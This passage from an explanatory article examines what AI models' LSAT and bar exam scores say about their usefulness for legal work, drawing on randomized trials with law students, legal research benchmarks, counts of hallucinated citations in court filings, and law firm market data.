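A chain of thought is also not enough by itself. The two small models in the table learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but they got little more than half of the April 2025 questions right. On a question about early paper money in Massachusetts, the 7B model did not recognize that the argument depends on playing cards being made of paper.

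Ku tried to improve this model by training a copy of it to grade reasoning, using LSAC's official explanations for 209 other questions. The model then wrote five answers to each question of the April 2025 test, and the copy picked the one with the best reasoning. This raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 49, while a majority vote among the same five answers got only 43 right. This small pilot tested only one model, but it suggests that the quality of a model's reasoning matters, as well as whether it reasons at all.

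### From 163 to 180

The 17-point gap between GPT-4's 163 and the later 180s may reflect differences in testing procedure as well as progress. Ku gave the models one question at a time, even when several questions belonged to the same reading passage, and used no worked examples. OpenAI used worked examples and a different, unnamed test form. LSAC's equating does not correct for such differences in procedure.

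The removal of logic games probably matters most. Without its 23 logic game questions, the June 2007 form would have 77 questions in the same proportions as the April 2025 test. Judging by its accuracy in AGIEval and the estimate from OpenAI's total, GPT-4 would have got roughly 64 to 68 of these right, or 83 to 88 percent, compared with 76 percent on OpenAI's full test. By this rough estimate, a third to a half of the rise from GPT-4's 76 percent to GPT-5's 98.7 percent comes from the change in the test. Reasoning models may well be good at logic games too, but Ku's questions included none.

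The LSAT has also become too easy to rank the strongest models. GPT-5 and Kimi both scored 180, the maximum, on the April 2025 test, although GPT-5 did better than Kimi on the older questions.

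## What the score suggested for legal work

OpenAI published GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 alongside a more striking result, a 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The debate about what GPT-4 meant for lawyers centred on the bar exam result because that exam is used to decide who may practise law. The LSAT score seemed consistent with the bar exam result.

### The bar exam and its reception

Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech's Chicago-Kent College of Law, gave GPT-4 the bar exam with the researcher Michael Bommarito and Casetext. Multiple-choice questions make up half of the exam, essays 30 percent and a performance test 20 percent. In the performance test, candidates write a document such as a memo from supplied materials, which is closer to a junior lawyer's work than anything in the LSAT. GPT-4 passed comfortably. Illinois Tech's press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023),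 gives its score as 297 and the highest pass mark in the country, Arizona's, as 273.

The university presented this as proof that an AI program can do complex legal tasks at least as well as people. Katz himself mostly discussed people using such programs. He called the technology a "force multiplier" that could bring legal services to those who couldn't afford them, and he urged lawyers to learn how to use it. The university also said GPT-4 produced fewer hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in reality, such as references to court cases that do not exist.

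Casetext sold AI tools to lawyers and stood to gain from a good result. In June 2023, three months after the announcement, Thomson Reuters agreed to buy the company for $650 million, in large part for its generative AI, as Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz note in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Casetext's financial interest doesn't make the score wrong. Martínez's own runs confirmed the multiple-choice half, though the essay half is less certain.

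Some of the doubts came from Stanford's CodeX center, which had helped with the exam. Two of its researchers, Ma and Mandal, asked what a model's ability to pass such tests represents. They called this unanswered question "The Big So What".

### From exam to practice

Treating GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 as evidence that it could do useful legal work means assuming that people with high scores do better at law school, that good law students become good lawyers, and that these patterns also hold for a language model.

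LSAC regularly compares LSAT scores with first-year grades and finds a modest correlation, about 0.4 within a typical law school, so scores account for roughly a sixth of the variation in grades. This figure understates the underlying link because each school admits students with fairly similar scores, which leaves the people who would probably have struggled most out of the data.

LSAT scores are much less useful for predicting how good a lawyer someone will be. Law professor Marjorie Shultz and psychologist Sheldon Zedeck, both at the University of California, Berkeley, asked lawyers, judges, clients and others what makes a lawyer effective. They identified 26 factors, including legal research, negotiation and the ability to listen, and collected ratings of law graduates on each. LSAT scores predicted ratings on only some of the factors, and only weakly.

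A model's score raises a further problem, because a model can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. A person who scores 163 can normally also follow a client's instructions and notice that a document is missing, so law schools don't need the LSAT to test for these skills. GPT-4 scored 163 although it probably got about two thirds of the logic games wrong, and it got only 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams. Its bar exam results were similarly uneven. According to Alexander, Martínez took GPT-4's weak essays as a sign that language models on their own struggle with the tasks that most resemble a lawyer's daily work.

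In March 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that a language model can answer a new question with much shallower reasoning than a person needs, because it has seen so many similar ones in training. Exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble professional work. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle tasks for which it has few similar examples to draw on, such as working out the consequences of a new court decision.

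Their clearest evidence came from programming. On the contest site Codeforces, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. They also objected that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasize subject knowledge, which language models are good at. They wanted researchers to study professionals who use AI instead of comparing models with professionals.

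The objection about subject knowledge does not apply to the LSAT, which requires none. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the LSAT directly tests skills lawyers need: finding the unstated assumption in an argument and working out what a text does and does not imply. Their point about memorized or familiar questions is also weaker for newer models, since the models that scored 180 in Ku's experiments did so on a test from after their training.

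The LSAT tests reasoning, which is only part of a lawyer's job. Each question supplies all the relevant facts and five possible answers, one of which is correct. A lawyer has to know the law or find it, check that a decision still stands and cite it accurately. The facts may be disputed or buried in thousands of documents, and the client may want something the law does not allow. The lawyer also has to draft the contract or brief, and is responsible for any mistakes in it.

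### Students with and without AI

In the summer of 2023, Choi and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for. They had 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School draft a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. They randomly chose which tasks each student did with GPT-4, gave the students several hours of training with it, and graded the work without knowing who had used it.

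GPT-4 made the students faster but hardly improved their work. The largest improvement on any task was 0.24 on a four-point grading scale, less than the step from a B to a B+, and on one task the average grade fell slightly. Where GPT-4 did improve the work, the weakest students gained most. The time savings were about the same for fast and slow students.

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found a similar limit when they gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 significantly improved answers to simple multiple-choice questions, but not to complex essay questions. An exam with only multiple-choice questions, like the scored part of the LSAT, was therefore likely to overstate how much GPT-4 could help with legal writing.

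Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview (an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1) and Vincent AI (a commercial product that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them). The 127 students, from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan, each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations (Needham, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 2025). The table combines the results of both trials, using figures for the newer tools from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

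| AI tool | Students | Effect on quality | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | −0.07 to +0.24 grade points across four tasks | 12–32% less on all four tasks |
| o1-preview | 127 | 10–28% better on four of six tasks | 12–28% less on five of six tasks |
| Vincent AI | 127 | 8–15% better on four of six tasks | 14–37% less on five of six tasks |

Quality improved mostly on litigation tasks, such as analyzing a complaint or writing a persuasive letter. Neither tool improved the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement. On three tasks, o1-preview improved the legal analysis as well as the clarity and professionalism of the writing. The effect on accuracy was mixed. LawNext counts 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent AI. Hallucinations were uncommon with either tool, since each was used for about 250 assignments.

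Schwarcz and colleagues reported that the significant gains in productivity ranged from 50 to 130 percent. But even o1-preview's largest time saving, combined with its largest improvement in quality, would raise quality per hour by only about 78 percent. The higher figures may come from averaging individual students' results, which gives a lot of weight to those who finished very quickly.

The two trials give some support to the idea that the LSAT measures an ability used in legal work. GPT-4 answered about three quarters of its LSAT questions correctly and o1 almost all of them, and of the two, o1 was the one that improved students' analysis, in an early version. But the trials used different tasks and students. Vincent AI also improved the work, and its main advantage was access to legal sources, which the LSAT doesn't measure.

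A third trial suggests that people can also rely on AI too much. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four Minnesota professors gave about 100 students a sequence of tasks. Students who used AI to summarize and combine legal sources did so 50 to 70 percent better than those who didn't, and they still did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. All the students then revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the strongest got worse.

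All three trials tested law students on short tasks set by their professors. Weaker students benefited most from GPT-4, so experienced lawyers may gain less if that pattern extends to them. But they may also be better at spotting the model's mistakes.

### Models working alone

A model that helps a law student may still be unable to do legal work by itself. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested whether models could do legal research on their own. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, based on invented situations so that a model could not just recall the answer. For each question, they listed everything a correct answer must contain, about nine points on average. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours. An answer passed only if it covered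 every point and all its sources checked out.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of thirteen models, passed on 42.9 percent of the questions. It earned 85.4 percent of the available credit, so its typical answer was mostly right but incomplete. Across all models, about 41 percent of the failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the central legal conclusion. The models did worst on family law and had particular trouble with questions that required reconciling several sources of law.

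Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on only 8.7 percent. This is the fairer comparison with the LSAT, which GPT-4 also took without looking anything up. Martínez argued that GPT-4 effectively took the bar exam "open-book" because it had absorbed so much text in training, but the 8.7 percent result shows that even a much newer model does poorly at finding and citing the law from memory.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built a benchmark closer to a complete assignment. Each task is a client matter with its own set of documents. The benchmark has 1,251 matters in 24 practice areas, with a median of 57 criteria per matter (Geng and Liu, *Parthenon Law*, 2026). Again, a model completes a matter only if it meets every criterion. The best completion rate rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization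 of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). Over the summer, the best score on Legal Research Bench's public leaderboard also rose, from 48 to 55 percent.

These percentages look low beside a perfect LSAT score partly because the two are scored differently. The LSAT gives credit for each question separately, and 76 correct answers out of 77 were enough for a 180 on the April 2025 test. A model that met each of 57 independent criteria 98.7 percent of the time, the same rate, would complete just under half of the matters that required all 57, and a model at 76 percent, GPT-4's rate on its LSAT, would complete almost none.

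The strict scoring makes sense for legal work, where one missed exception can reverse the conclusion. But when Drozdov and colleagues had lawyers grade the same answers, the lawyers did not always agree on which ones passed, so even an excellent lawyer would probably score below 100 percent. The published scores compare models with each other. A failed answer could still save a lawyer hours if the lawyer finds the gap.

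### Invented citations

In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of what can go wrong when lawyers trust a chatbot. Legal software companies promised that their products would avoid the problem by retrieving real documents first. Casetext advertised this method as "eliminating" hallucinations.

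Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, less often than GPT-4. The researchers also counted false statements about the law and citations of real sources that did not support the claim as hallucinations, so the figures do not mean that up to a third of the answers cited invented cases.

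Courts have since dealt with many more such filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a database of decisions in cases where someone submitted AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

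The numbers are falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall. His database only includes cases that a court noticed and he found, so the true number is higher. The counts for the latest quarters may also still rise.

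Fake citations are also the easiest mistakes to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped a client's strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Such a brief can look competent, so finding the mistake takes someone who knows the case, and checking uses up some of the time the lawyer saved by using AI.

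### Clients and law firms

Katz hoped in 2023 that AI would help people who could not afford a lawyer. There are signs that it has at least helped them go to court. For nearly two decades from fiscal 2005, the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. It reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots, and estimated a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points since 2022. Allowing for an earlier upward trend reduced the estimate to 5.7 points.

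The rise was especially large in civil rights cases, where people have to write a detailed complaint. Household spending on legal services did not fall, so without AI, many of these people might have dropped their claims rather than hired a lawyer. The comparison cannot prove that AI caused the rise. The people who went to court also did not necessarily win, and Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

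The market for lawyers shows little sign that AI is replacing them, although a model described as "on par with or better than humans" might be expected to. Revenue at the 100 largest US law firms grew 13 percent in 2025, while billable hours in a sample of 50 of them were almost unchanged. Companies did not clearly shift legal work to their own staff either, since 29.0 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7 percent in 2019. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, suggest that models' unreliability on long assignments may be one reason, though employment could also be slow to react.
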